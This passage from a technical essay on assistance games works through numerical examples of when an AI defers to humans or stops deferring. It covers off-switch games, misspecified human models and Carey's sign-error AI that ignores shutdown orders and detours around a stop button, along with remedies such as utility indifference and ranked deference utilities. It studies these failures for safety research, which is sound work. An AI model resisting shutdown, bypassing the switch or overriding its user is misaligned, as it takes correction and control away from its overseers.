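where b is the probability that she is an operator who minds. With a cost of 100 for asking and none for stepping in, the threshold is the 12% given earlier. If stepping in costs 200, it rises to 100/640, or about 16%. How often grasps are hazardous doesn't affect the threshold, because the robot asks only after it has detected a hazard. It affects only the total gain. If 30% of grasps are hazardous and b is one half, this policy is worth 0.3 × (420 − 100) = 96 more per grasp than never asking.

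An operator who infers nothing from the robot's question judges the grasp by its average value, 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and allows it, so the robot has no reason to ask. She would step in only if she thought more than 34% of grasps were hazardous, or more than about 50% if stepping in cost her 200. The cost of stepping in therefore raises both her threshold and the robot's, while the cost of asking affects only the robot's.

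Over repeated rounds, the robot can ask about a grasp that it expects her to allow, so that she takes the danger into account next time without first seeing an accident. If rewards count for 10% less with each later round, always asking about hazards beats never asking when b is above about 13%. The paper doesn't compare always asking with letting her learn from an accident.

The robot in this game can go ahead or ask, but it can't decide to stop by itself. Even if it is certain that the operator would object, it loses 100 by asking her. Suppose we add an off switch that the robot can use freely, and a hazardous grasp is worth 400 to an operator who doesn't mind accidents. Asking is then better than stopping only if (1 − b) × 400 is more than 100, so the robot asks when b is between 12% and 75%. Above 75%, it stops. Once the robot is certain about θ, it no longer asks, because it already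 knows the relevant fact about the world. It could have a reason to keep asking only if the human knew facts that it didn't.

### A human who is still finding out what she wants

Sometimes neither the human nor the AI knows θ. Someone who has never had a tidy mailbox may not know whether she would like one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. In each round, the human suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the human experiences the reward. The robot sees her suggestions but never the rewards.

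This is still a POMDP, but the hidden state now includes what the human has learned so far as well as θ. Her suggestions are evidence about her experience, and only indirectly about her preferences.

If the human already knew θ and suggested the best arm most often, the robot could follow her most frequent suggestion and lose only a finite amount in total, however long the game lasted. The same rule can fail badly if she is still learning. Suppose a familiar arm always gives a reward of 0.5, a new arm gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and she always suggests the arm with the best average so far. If her first try of the new arm gives 0, which happens one time in five, she goes back to the familiar arm for good. The robot treats her consistency as a settled preference and follows her, so they lose an average of 0.3 a round from then on. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can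 avoid this failure by trying every arm now and then, even when she doesn't suggest it.

They also simulated five learning strategies on a four-armed bandit. For three of the five, a robot that assumed the human already knew what she wanted had a worse estimate of the rewards after five suggestions than it started with. Over 50 rounds, the human did worse with help based on this assumption than with no help, in every case but one. With the right model of her learning, the robot improved the results of all four strategies that weren't already close to optimal.

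The easiest person to help was a weaker learner, who repeats the last arm if it gave a reward and switches at random if it didn't. She never settles on the best arm, but the robot can infer from her next suggestion whether the last arm gave a reward, so it can learn as well as if it saw the rewards itself. With its help, she earned 3.5 less reward than she would have by always using the best arm, compared with 3.2 less for the best unaided learner.

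Here the robot does better to treat the human's suggestions as evidence of what she knows, because obeying them would repeat her mistakes. Deferring also becomes useful later, once she has had a chance to learn. In a variant of the game, the robot chooses in each round between pulling an arm itself and letting her choose. The trained robot first pulled the arms itself, which let her learn what they were like. It then watched her choose for several rounds, and for the rest of the game it pulled the arm it judged best.

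The mail formula shows why the incentive can rise before it falls. While the user has no idea whether she wants archiving, her answer is right half the time, so at even odds Δ is 10 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. After a trial month her answers might be right 90% of the time, which would raise Δ to 4 even though the assistant has learned nothing new about her wishes. The trial has to be reversible, so it can work for archiving mail but not for deleting it.

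An AI watching a person who always picks the best option learns little about how the others compare. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner's early experiments do reveal this, and that the accuracy of the estimates depends on how much she explores. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) aims only to recover the learner's own estimates of how the options compare. An observer who doesn't see the rewards can't identify the option that is truly best, so if the learner gave up on a good option too early, the AI will share her mistake.

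*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead describes a human who can compare the options she is given, with some error, but doesn't know how to find better ones. She takes part because she expects the AI to recommend something better than the status quo. Her judgement is still useful to the AI, provided it shows her the options before acting on them.

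An AI that models how a person learns can also influence what she learns. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), a robot whose only aim was to complete a task with as little assistance as possible worked harder at the start, because this brought the person's understanding into line with its own and saved effort later. The paper also considers robots that change what the person wants, again without being told to. If a robot does this, her later approval is weaker evidence that it chose well, because its earlier actions helped produce that approval.

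## Checking for errors in the AI's model of the human

Defenders of assistance games say that an AI's refusal to defer is harmful only if its model is wrong. We therefore need to know which errors make an AI stop deferring too soon, and whether anyone would notice them in time. The error may be in the set of θ values the AI considers, in its prior, or in its assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

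### Hints that are less reliable than the AI assumes

The mail assistant assumes that each hint is right 80% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 60%. A hint in favour of archiving should then multiply the odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), but the assistant multiplies them by 4. The table shows the situation after two hints in favour, for a user who answers questions wrongly 10% of the time and doesn't mind being interrupted.

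| | Assistant's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that she wants archiving | 0.941 | 0.692 |
| Value of archiving at once | 8.82 | 3.85 |
| Value of asking and obeying | 8.41 | 5.92 |
| Incentive to defer, Δ | −0.41 | 2.08 |

The assistant archives without asking, and the user loses about 2.08 per decision on average.

She loses less from the opposite mistake. If the hints are right 80% of the time and the assistant assumes 60%, it asks an unnecessary question after two hints, which loses her 0.41. In this example, an unnecessary question loses her at most 1, while skipping a useful one can lose her up to 4.

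With enough hints, the overconfident assistant would still find the right answer, because right hints outnumber wrong ones. But it stops asking as soon as one answer leads by two hints. The wrong answer reaches that lead first 31% of the time, while the assistant estimates that this happens only 6% of the time.

When the assistant stops asking, it also loses the evidence that could expose its mistake. If it kept asking in this position, it would expect to hear "no" 15% of the time but would actually hear it 35% of the time. The assistant can't detect the mistake from the first two hints alone, because it expected them to agree more often than not.

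### When none of the candidates is true

Now suppose the user doesn't want archiving but complains about clutter out of habit, so that 60% of her hints favour it. The assistant considers only two kinds of user, those whose hints favour archiving 80% of the time and those whose hints favour it 20% of the time, and she is neither. After 50 hints, about 30 favour archiving and 20 don't. A lead of ten makes the odds 4¹⁰ to 1, so the assistant wrongly concludes that she wants archiving, at odds of about a million to one. After 100 hints, the odds are typically about a trillion to one.

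Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a general result of this kind. When no candidate is true, the belief settles near the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a measure of how badly a candidate predicts the data. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) gives the approximate belief after n observations:

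b(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(−n · (d(θ) − d*))

Here d(θ) is the divergence of candidate θ and d* is the smallest divergence of any candidate. For the user who complains out of habit, d is 0.105 for "wants archiving" and 0.382 for "doesn't". The difference is 0.277, so each hint typically multiplies the odds by about 1.32.

The AI settles on the candidate that best predicts her behaviour, which may be wrong about what she wants. More data makes the AI surer of that candidate without making the candidate more correct. Some modelling errors do no lasting harm, though. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a statistician who wrongly assumes normally distributed noise when fitting a curve can still recover the right curve.

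If two candidates are equally far from the truth, the belief may never settle on either. Suppose each of the user's hints is random, equally likely to be in favour or against. After 100 hints, one side typically leads by about eight, and the assistant gives odds of 65,000 to one in favour of whichever answer is ahead by chance.

An agent that only updates by Bayes' rule can't discover that its model of the human is wrong. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, such an agent gives zero probability to ever seeing data that would keep it from the truth. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis is not an easy fix, because the agent would have to assign a probability to each observation under that hypothesis, and those probabilities would substantially change all its other beliefs.

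The same paper recommends that the designer check the model from outside, by using the fitted model to simulate data and comparing the results with the real data. In the mail example, if the user wants archiving, the assistant's model predicts that about 40 of her 50 hints will favour it. The model predicts a count of 30 or below less than once in a thousand times. With 30 such hints, the designer therefore has strong evidence that the model is wrong, even though the assistant is a million to one sure that she wants archiving.

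This check doesn't identify the error, because a user who wants archiving but hints carelessly would also favour it 60% of the time. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to learn both what a person wants and how she behaves from the same data. The check also needs dozens of hints, but the assistant may stop asking after two.

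### A sign error in the reward function

So far the AI has misjudged the human's behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) instead gives the AI a faulty formula for the reward itself. Its example modifies the supervision POMDP, the game in which the AI can refuse orders. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The AI can take a safe action or a risky one, and if it starts the risky one, it reaches a state where it can still shut down.

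In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ.

| | True value, θ = 0 | True value, θ = 1 | Faulty AI's value, θ = 0 | Faulty AI's value, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 2 | −50 | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The faulty AI always takes the risky action because it calculates that this action is better whatever θ is. In the 5% of cases where the AI is faulty and θ is 1, the result is −50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the game's expected value to the human is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

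Ordering the AI to shut down doesn't help. The AI treats an order as evidence about θ, but continuing looks better than shutdown for both values of θ. It also assumes the human chooses at random less than 1% of the time, so it interprets her order as one of these rare random choices and continues. The theorems that support deference don't apply here, because they assume the AI's belief comes from a correct model.

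The AI ignores the order because it gives the truth a probability of exactly zero. Suppose instead that it saw a 1% chance that its formula had the wrong sign, and assumed that the human chose at random 1% of the time. A shutdown order would then raise its probability that continuing was worth −50 from 0.5% to about 60%, and it would shut down. A small doubt about the right thing is therefore enough, but Carey argues that designers can't rely on this, since the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

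His alternative is to hard-code the AI to shut down when told to. The human can then order the safe action first and shutdown second. A working AI takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty one starts on the risky action, receives the second order and earns 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. (She can do better by allowing the risky action when θ is 0, which raises the value to 1.45.)

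The hard-coded stop works only if the AI reaches the state where the human can use it. If there is another route to the same outcome, the faulty AI takes it, because it expects that she might press the button by mistake. The loss of 50 returns. Carey tries two ways of changing the AI's reward to prevent this:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty AI stop, but a working AI stops too, so the human gains nothing.
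- Exact compensation for shutdown, the idea that Soares and colleagues analysed, makes the AI indifferent once it reaches the button. If the detour has a small cost, the AI doesn't take it. But if the detour brings a small gain, for example because the AI can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button again.

The example shows that the AI's willingness to stop can depend on the same code that has gone wrong. Carey would prefer it to depend on one small module that programmers can verify. The example's probabilities and payoffs are invented, so it can't show how common such failures are.

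*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers a more hopeful result for its own design, which rewards a working off switch separately. In that design, violations of corrigibility grow at most in proportion to the error in the learned utility, divided by safety margins that the designer chooses. This helps when errors are small, but Carey's sign error changes the value of an outcome by 104, so a designer would need very large margins to absorb it.

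### Missing features and the ten-order test

Milli and colleagues studied errors in the set Θ. In their simulations, some robots lacked some of the features that the human cares about, and others had irrelevant extra ones.

A robot with missing features obeyed less than it would have with the correct model, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra features obeyed more, but it still outperformed blind obedience and eventually reached the maximum advantage, because it could learn that the extra features had no weight. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model.

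A hotel example shows why a missing feature leads to disobedience. Alice can choose a cheap noisy hotel, a mid-priced quiet one, or an expensive noisy one. She orders the quiet one. If the robot's model contains only price, no θ makes the mid-priced hotel the best, so the robot overrides her. If the model also includes noise level, her order makes sense.

An error about how rational the human is can be less serious. The noisily rational formula depends on θ only through the product βθ. If the robot assumes a β twice as high as the real one, its maximum likelihood estimate of θ is half as large. The robot still acts as before, because halving every weight doesn't change which action is best. This doesn't hold for the theoretically optimal robot, because it weighs the human's orders against its prior, and β determines how much those orders count.

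This advantage applies only to orders the robot has already heard. A robot that keeps a single best estimate has no reason to ask, as in Benavoli and colleagues' simulations.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. It relies on their earlier result that a maximum likelihood robot follows any first order that would be optimal under some θ.

1. The robot obeys the human for the first ten rounds.
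2. For each of these orders, it works out whether it would have followed the order if it had been the first one.
3. If the share it would have followed is close to 100%, it begins to act on its own estimate. Otherwise it keeps obeying for good.

In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. But the test depends on a property of the maximum likelihood estimate, and Milli and colleagues don't know of a similarly simple test for the optimal robot.

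A robot can also pass the test with a bad model. In the mail example there are only two possible orders, and each is best for one of the two values of θ, so the assistant would pass no matter what the user did. Carey describes a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the human choose the good one every time, predicts her perfectly, and then performs the bad one forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot passes the test but never shuts down.

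### Reading actions literally or as signals

The AI may also be wrong about why people choose their actions. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a literal robot assumes the human builds as if she were alone. If it starts out assigning the wrong shape a probability above 2/3, she can't correct it.

A similar limit applies whenever her move is good for both goals. Suppose it is one of k equally good moves for the goal she has, and one of m for the other goal, where m is at least k. However rational she is, the literal robot's belief in her goal can rise only from b to

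m · b / (m · b + k · (1 − b))

If she wants shape A and places a block at the side, k is 1 and m is 2. The robot's belief in A then rises only from 0.2 to 1/3, so it still builds shape B. In a longer task she could repeat the signal. Each such move doubles the odds of A, so she would need three in total to make A the more likely goal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that interprets the human's moves as deliberate signals. It models her as someone who knows she is dealing with a literal robot and picks the move that will get the best response from it. The literal robot in this model sometimes makes mistakes, more often when its options look similar in value.

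In one example, the starting belief in A is 0.2, the literal robot's β is 1, and each correct block earns 1 while each wrong one loses 1. If the human places a block at the side, the literal robot also places one there 34% of the time. If she places a block on top, the robot is sure that she wants B, and it wrongly adds another on top only 12% of the time.

| What she wants | Value of a block at the side | Value of a block on top |
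|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Shape B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If the human were building alone, both moves would be equally good for B. Once she accounts for the literal robot's mistakes, placing a block on top is better, so a perfectly rational human who wants B never places one at the side. A robot that expects this treats a block at the side as proof that the human wants A, whatever its starting belief, so she can now correct it in one step.

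The result requires three conditions:

- Each goal has its own best signals, which are not also best for another goal.
- Signalling is free, meaning that the pair can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- The human chooses almost perfectly. In this example, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in A to 0.71 if her β is 5, but only to 0.31 if it is 1. If the imagined literal robot hardly ever slips, the difference between her two moves almost disappears, and she has to be exponentially more reliable.

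In the limit of perfect rationality, the first two conditions guarantee that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game. An algorithm can check these conditions and find the signals about as fast as it could plan for a known goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in simulation, on two shapes. They leave open the case of games in which one move is the best signal for several goals.

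However, real people may not be signalling. Suppose 20% of people want A and the robot knows this. If everyone is perfectly rational, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | People who signal | People who build as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Robot that reads signals | 100% | 60% |

The literal robot always builds B. The other robot builds the right shape for everyone who wants A, but it fails half of those who want B and aren't signalling, because they place a block at the side half the time. The other robot is better here only if more than half of people signal.

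Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that of the robot's two possible mistakes, taking a signal literally is never worse than finding a signal where there is none. This is because the literal robot is the best partner for people who don't signal, and people who signal do at least as well with it as people who don't.

They also used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through a grid whose coloured tiles were safe or dangerous. Some played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. The literal robot inferred the dangerous colours at least as accurately as the signal-reading robot, even from the people who were trying to teach. One reason is that the signalling model fit only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. But in simulations this mixture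 lowered the signal-reading robot's accuracy by only about ten percentage points, which wasn't enough to explain the result.

A model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse at inferring what they want, as Milli and Dragan show with a small example. The better predictor gets the frequency of each behaviour right, but the prior treats two goals as equally common when one is twice as common as the other. The worse predictor's errors happen to cancel the error in the prior.

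Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that reads signals responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. A person who wants B and gets A can learn to place her block on top next time. With the literal robot, nothing a person does will get her A. This is a good argument for a robot that people use repeatedly, but it assumes they can work out how the robot interprets their actions and that the first mistake isn't serious.

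### How far a small error can spread

Designers will never have a perfect model of human behaviour, so they need to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows which errors the standard models tolerate when the AI has unlimited data. An AI that assumes the human is noisily rational will find the best policy if the human takes every action at least occasionally and the best action more often than any other. This result covers the user whose hints are right 60% of the time, but not the one who complains out of habit.

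If the AI also has to rank all the other policies correctly, β is the only part of its model of the human that it can get wrong. An AI that assumes a perfectly rational human has no margin for error.

In 2023 they assumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. Their 2024 paper shows that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the AI is even slightly wrong about how much the human discounts the future, or about how her actions affect the world, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5 in the reward it infers. A tiny difference in her observed behaviour can lead to an error close to 1.

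For example, two people might choose noisily and barely care about the outcome. One slightly prefers archiving and the other slightly prefers the opposite, so they behave almost identically, and a minor error in the AI's model is enough to make it mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate's scale ignores how strongly people care, so it counts this mistake as a complete reversal even though it matters little to either person.

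The AI can also misjudge people who care a great deal. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who plans only four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the robot's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did.

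An AI can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose an app makes a user either archive or delete her mail, and she archives it to avoid losing it. An assistant that thinks she could have left it alone will conclude that she likes archiving. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that, in the most extreme case, such an error pushes the robot strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Other errors of this type do much less damage.

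Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a human can be arbitrarily close to the AI's model and still mislead it badly, but their proof changes her behaviour at exactly the actions the AI happens to observe. If her behaviour instead varies smoothly with θ, in a sense they call strong log-concavity, the expected error has a limit:

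𝔼[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D

θ̃ is the AI's estimate, θ* is the truth, and D is the average divergence between her real behaviour and the model. The constant c is larger when her behaviour depends more sharply on θ. Under this condition, a better model of the human always lowers the limit on the error.

The researchers tested this with recordings of ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of this behaviour into the AI's model of the player, the AI's estimate of the landing site steadily improved, and small errors in the model never led to very large errors in the estimate.

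Skalse and Abate object that two values of θ can be close together and still rank policies in opposite ways, and that nobody has shown that log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and warn that a designer who relies on the limit in such a case could get a very bad estimate without knowing it.

A good estimate of θ also doesn't guarantee that an AI will defer when it should. Hong and colleagues measured the error in a single best estimate, but deference depends on how much probability the AI gives to the alternatives. After two hints, the mail assistant was right that the user probably wanted archiving, but it still should have asked her.

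## Choosing a remedy

An AI with a correct model may stop asking once it is sure enough of θ, and an AI with a wrong model can stop much too early. A designer who wants deference to last can try to keep the AI's uncertainty from running out, or can give the AI a reason to defer that doesn't depend on uncertainty. (Hard-coded shutdown, a trial period of obedience and reading actions as signals can supplement either approach.)

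### Making the AI less sure than it should be

The simplest remedy is to make the AI more uncertain about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how customers' preferences vary, and the robot will receive a noisy estimate of what its customer wants. If the designer programs the robot to treat the estimate as noisier than it is, the robot stays more uncertain and has a stronger incentive to defer. However, the customer gets the most value when the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

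The mail assistant example shows what goes wrong on either side. The assistant's hints are right 80% of the time, the user answers 10% of questions wrongly, and there is no penalty for asking. The table gives the expected value of a decision, starting from even odds, for different values of hint accuracy that the designer might program in.

| Reliability the assistant assumes | Value after one hint | Value after two hints |
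|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 80% (correct) | 4 | 4.28 |
| 95% | 3 | 4.28 |

The underconfident assistant still asks after two hints agree, when it would do better to decide alone. The overconfident one acts on a single hint when it should ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that the loss from inducing deference this way grows with the number of options. Suppose the assistant proposes one of several folders for the mail. The right folder is worth 10, and any other is worth 0 because the user rejects it. The assistant's evidence points to the right folder 80% of the time, so using it earns 8 on average. If the assistant is so uncertain that it ignores the evidence, it picks at random, which earns an average of 5 with two folders but only 1 with ten. With less false uncertainty, the assistant might still rank the same folder first, and then the only loss would be from unnecessary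 questions.

False uncertainty also wears off. An assistant that assumes hints are 60% reliable stops asking when one answer leads by six hints instead of two. Reaching that lead takes about ten hints on average instead of three. The false assumption therefore makes the assistant less useful and only delays the point at which it stops asking by about seven hints.

### Preferences that change

Uncertainty can also last for a legitimate reason, which is that people change their minds. Suppose the user's wish about her mail flips with probability δ between one decision and the next, where δ is less than one half. If the assistant's belief was b after the last decision, its belief before any new hint is

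b(1 − δ) + (1 − b)δ

Even if b was 1, this is only 1 − δ. The assistant therefore always has at least a probability δ of being wrong, and the earlier formula for the mail example gives

Δ ≥ 10 · (δ − ε) − c

If asking a question carries no penalty and the user's error rate ε is below δ, the assistant asks before every decision, no matter how long it has worked for her.

In practice, δ may be small. If she changes her mind about once a year and the assistant makes one decision a day, δ is about 0.3%, and few people answer questions with an error rate that low. The assistant then asks only occasionally, and its confidence decays between questions if it gets no other evidence. If her error rate is 10%, an assistant that considers only the current decision asks about every five weeks, as long as her answers keep confirming what it believed.

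A steady supply of hints weakens this protection. Suppose δ and ε are both 10% and one hint arrives before each decision. After a long run of agreeing hints, Δ falls from about 0.3 just before the next hint to about −0.6 after it, if that hint also agrees. An assistant that can wait for the hint therefore usually has no reason to ask. Changing preferences keep the AI uncertain, but they don't solve the problem of fully updated deference.

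Programming in a large δ regardless of its true value can hurt the user, because the assistant acts on the value it is given. Suppose the user never changes her mind, but the designer has set δ to 20%. The assistant will keep asking her before every decision indefinitely. Because she sometimes answers wrongly, she loses an average of 1 per decision compared with using an assistant that has learned what she wants. The assistant also asks again after she refuses, because a "no" that lowers its belief to 0.1 leaves it at 0.26 by the next decision.

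If the assistant can learn δ from experience, it will discover that the designer's figure is false. Suppose it starts with even odds on δ being 20% or 0, and then sees clearly that her wish has stayed the same through 20 chances to change. If δ is 20%, the probability of that is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so the odds are now about 87 to 1 that δ is 0. If the assistant can't learn δ, the designer has deliberately built in a misspecification.

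A model with a changing θ must also specify what changes it. If the assistant's own actions can change θ, the assistant might gain by making its user easier to please. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* rules this out by setting all the preferences in advance.

### Compensating the AI for being switched off

Other remedies don't rely on uncertainty at all. The oldest of them is utility indifference, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* credits to Stuart Armstrong (2010). The designer adds a payment that the AI receives if someone presses the off switch. It equals the value the AI would have expected without the press, minus the value of being off. If P is the probability of a press and V is the expected value without one, the AI's total is

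P · V + (1 − P) · V = V

P has dropped out, so the AI has no reason to prevent or cause the press. This remains true as the AI learns about θ. If nobody switches the AI off, it is as useful as before.

The design has several known faults. The AI won't make any effort to keep the switch working, and it will avoid the switch for even a small side benefit. According to *Core Safety Values*, the design also fails to ensure that the AI is honest or that any agents it creates inherit its indifference.

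Because P has dropped out of the equation, the AI also plans as if nobody will ever switch it off. Suppose the mail assistant can reorganise a mailbox in two ways. The fast way is worth 10 if it finishes, but −50 if the user stops it halfway and is left with a mess. The careful way is worth 9 if it finishes and 0 if she stops it. If there is a 20% chance that she stops it, the fast way is worth −2 to her on average and the careful way 7.2. The indifferent assistant compares 10 with 9 and chooses the fast way.

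Unlike the uncertain robot in the off-switch game, an indifferent agent has no positive reason to leave the switch alone, but its indifference doesn't depend on uncertainty.

### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, proposes rewarding deference directly. The AI's utility is a weighted sum of five terms, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the rest. The weights below illustrate this for the mail example and assume that any irreversible step scores −0.1 or lower on caution.

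| Term | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing and waiting; −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off | 313 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as if the AI had done nothing; otherwise negative, down to −1 | 203 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the AI states is true; otherwise −1 | 202 |
| Caution | 0 if a set of other measures stays as it would have been had the AI done nothing; otherwise negative, down to −1 | 201 |
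| Task | The value of the outcome, from −10 to 10 | 1 |

If the assistant acts unasked instead of waiting, it loses 2 × 313 = 626 on deference and can gain at most 404 + 201 + 20 = 625 on truthfulness, caution and the task. Acting unasked is therefore never worthwhile, provided that waiting doesn't interfere with the switch. This comparison doesn't depend on the assistant's belief about θ or the human's error rate. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, in a single round, the best policy always waits for the human, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth, and pursues the task only after doing so.

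One of the caution measures compares the AI's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. If programmers are already changing those values, resisting that correction also counts as a deviation.

The drawback is that the AI defers when it shouldn't. An assistant that knows what the user wants still asks her every time. If she errs 10% of the time, she loses 1 per decision on average, plus whatever she loses from the interruptions. In the single-round game, where archiving is the only action available, the assistant proposes it even when it is certain that she doesn't want it, because switching itself off would lose 626. She then approves it by mistake 10% of the time. The many-round version can avoid this by letting the AI propose doing nothing.

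The paper proves that the design benefits the human on average if being switched off is harmless and she is "vigilant", meaning that she stops any action that looks worse than shutdown given what she has seen and heard. A vigilant human is close to the rational human of the original off-switch game. Whether she benefits still depends on her rationality, although whether the AI defers no longer does.

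Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds, to AIs that create other AIs, and to terms that the AI has learned with some error. Its conditions are very restrictive, though. The safety margins left over by the weights must exceed

2γ / (1 − γ) × (the sum of the first four weights, plus the largest possible task reward)

where γ is the discount factor. For a γ of 0.99, the margins would have to be 198 times that total, but no margin can be more than twice it. Working through the inequalities shows that no choice of weights satisfies them unless γ is below 1/11, so the theorem covers only an AI that values a reward one round away at less than a tenth of the same reward now. The limit on the probability of failure also grows very fast with the number of rounds. At a γ of 0.05, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error by about 540 billion.

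The paper also proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every POMDP that contains a shutdown action, a way to tamper with the reward, and disasters that the reward fails to penalise. It argues that the gaps between the weights avoid this result. But the five terms still add up to one number, and if the AI could replace that number with a larger constant, no choice of weights would stop it. The design therefore depends on preventing the AI from tampering with the values.

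If an attacker does overwrite them, no general test can determine whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. A general test would solve the halting problem, and no program can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. The published version states that the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models. A longer version suggests ways to measure each term in such models, but lists agents that use tools for hours as unsolved.

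### When a person can't rank her options

People sometimes hesitate because they have conflicting aims. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that an AI can mistake this hesitation for irrationality and so stop deferring.

Suppose archiving is worth +10 to the user for tidiness and −6 for ease of finding things. When she has to choose, the weight she gives tidiness varies from day to day around one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ease of finding things gets the rest. She refuses archiving when the weight on tidiness falls below 0.375, which happens about 11% of the time. An assistant that assumes she has a single scale values archiving at 2 and treats her refusals as mistakes. If it is certain of that value, it expects to lose 0.21 by asking, so it archives without asking her.

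The remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare two options, and to have the AI learn several utilities instead of one. The AI then treats one action as better than another only if it scores higher on every utility. Under another rule in the paper, the action only has to be best on at least one. Under the first rule, archiving the mail and leaving it alone are both acceptable, and the assistant has no grounds for overruling her. The paper proves that, under this rule, no alternative is better than deferring if the human is rational, even for an AI that is certain of all her utilities.

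This preserves her right to settle her own trade-offs, but the AI is often unable to choose by itself, and it needs more data because several utilities are harder to learn than one. The paper therefore predicts that it will defer more often. The paper also criticises the usual way of training language models on human preferences, in which annotators must pick one of two answers even when they find them incomparable.

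However, the lack of a better alternative is weaker than a positive reason to defer. The protection also disappears if the human makes real mistakes, because an AI that is certain of her utilities then does better by every standard if it acts without her, as in the original game.

### Putting shutdown on a level of its own

The same paper treats shutdown separately. It requires that the AI never block a shutdown when told to stop and never cause one when told to continue, and that the value of shutdown not depend on the task. It proves that these requirements can be met together only if the value of being off depends on the human's command. For example, the designer could give the AI a bonus for matching the command, whatever it is.

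Any finite bonus for stopping when told fails if enough tasks remain. If the bonus is 15 and each unfinished task is worth 10, the AI stops when one task is left but carries on when two are left, because 20 is more than 15. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity plus 3, so the AI can no longer tell a good job from a bad one.

The solution is for the AI to check first which option obeys the command, and to consider the task only if there is a tie. Utilities like this are called non-Archimedean because no number of gains on the task can equal one gain in obedience.

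The paper recommends building this ranking into the AI rather than having the AI learn it. If the training data don't record what the human ordered in each case, the AI learns to prefer whichever was more common, being off or staying on, regardless of what the human orders.

A strict ranking is hard to apply when the world is uncertain. The paper gives the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above all errands. Every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident, so the robot may refuse to drive out for coffee. The paper argues that shutdown should be easier because the order is clear and people can prepare for its effects, just as an airliner carries a pilot who can take over from the autopilot. But a similar difficulty remains if the AI can't be certain that it will obey. It would reject an action that raised the chance of disobeying by one in a trillion in favor of one that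 didn't, whatever the tasks were worth. The finite weights in *Core Safety Values* avoid this, but only by limiting how much the task can be worth in each round.

Below the shutdown level, the design is an ordinary assistance game. The AI stops when told, however sure it is about θ. Whether it asks before acting still depends on Δ, so with a fallible human, this kind of deference still fades as its uncertainty shrinks. The paper leaves implementing the two levels in a real system to future work. It also doesn't cover planning over time, where an AI might accept a loss now to tamper with the switch later.

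### Learning that people want to stay in control

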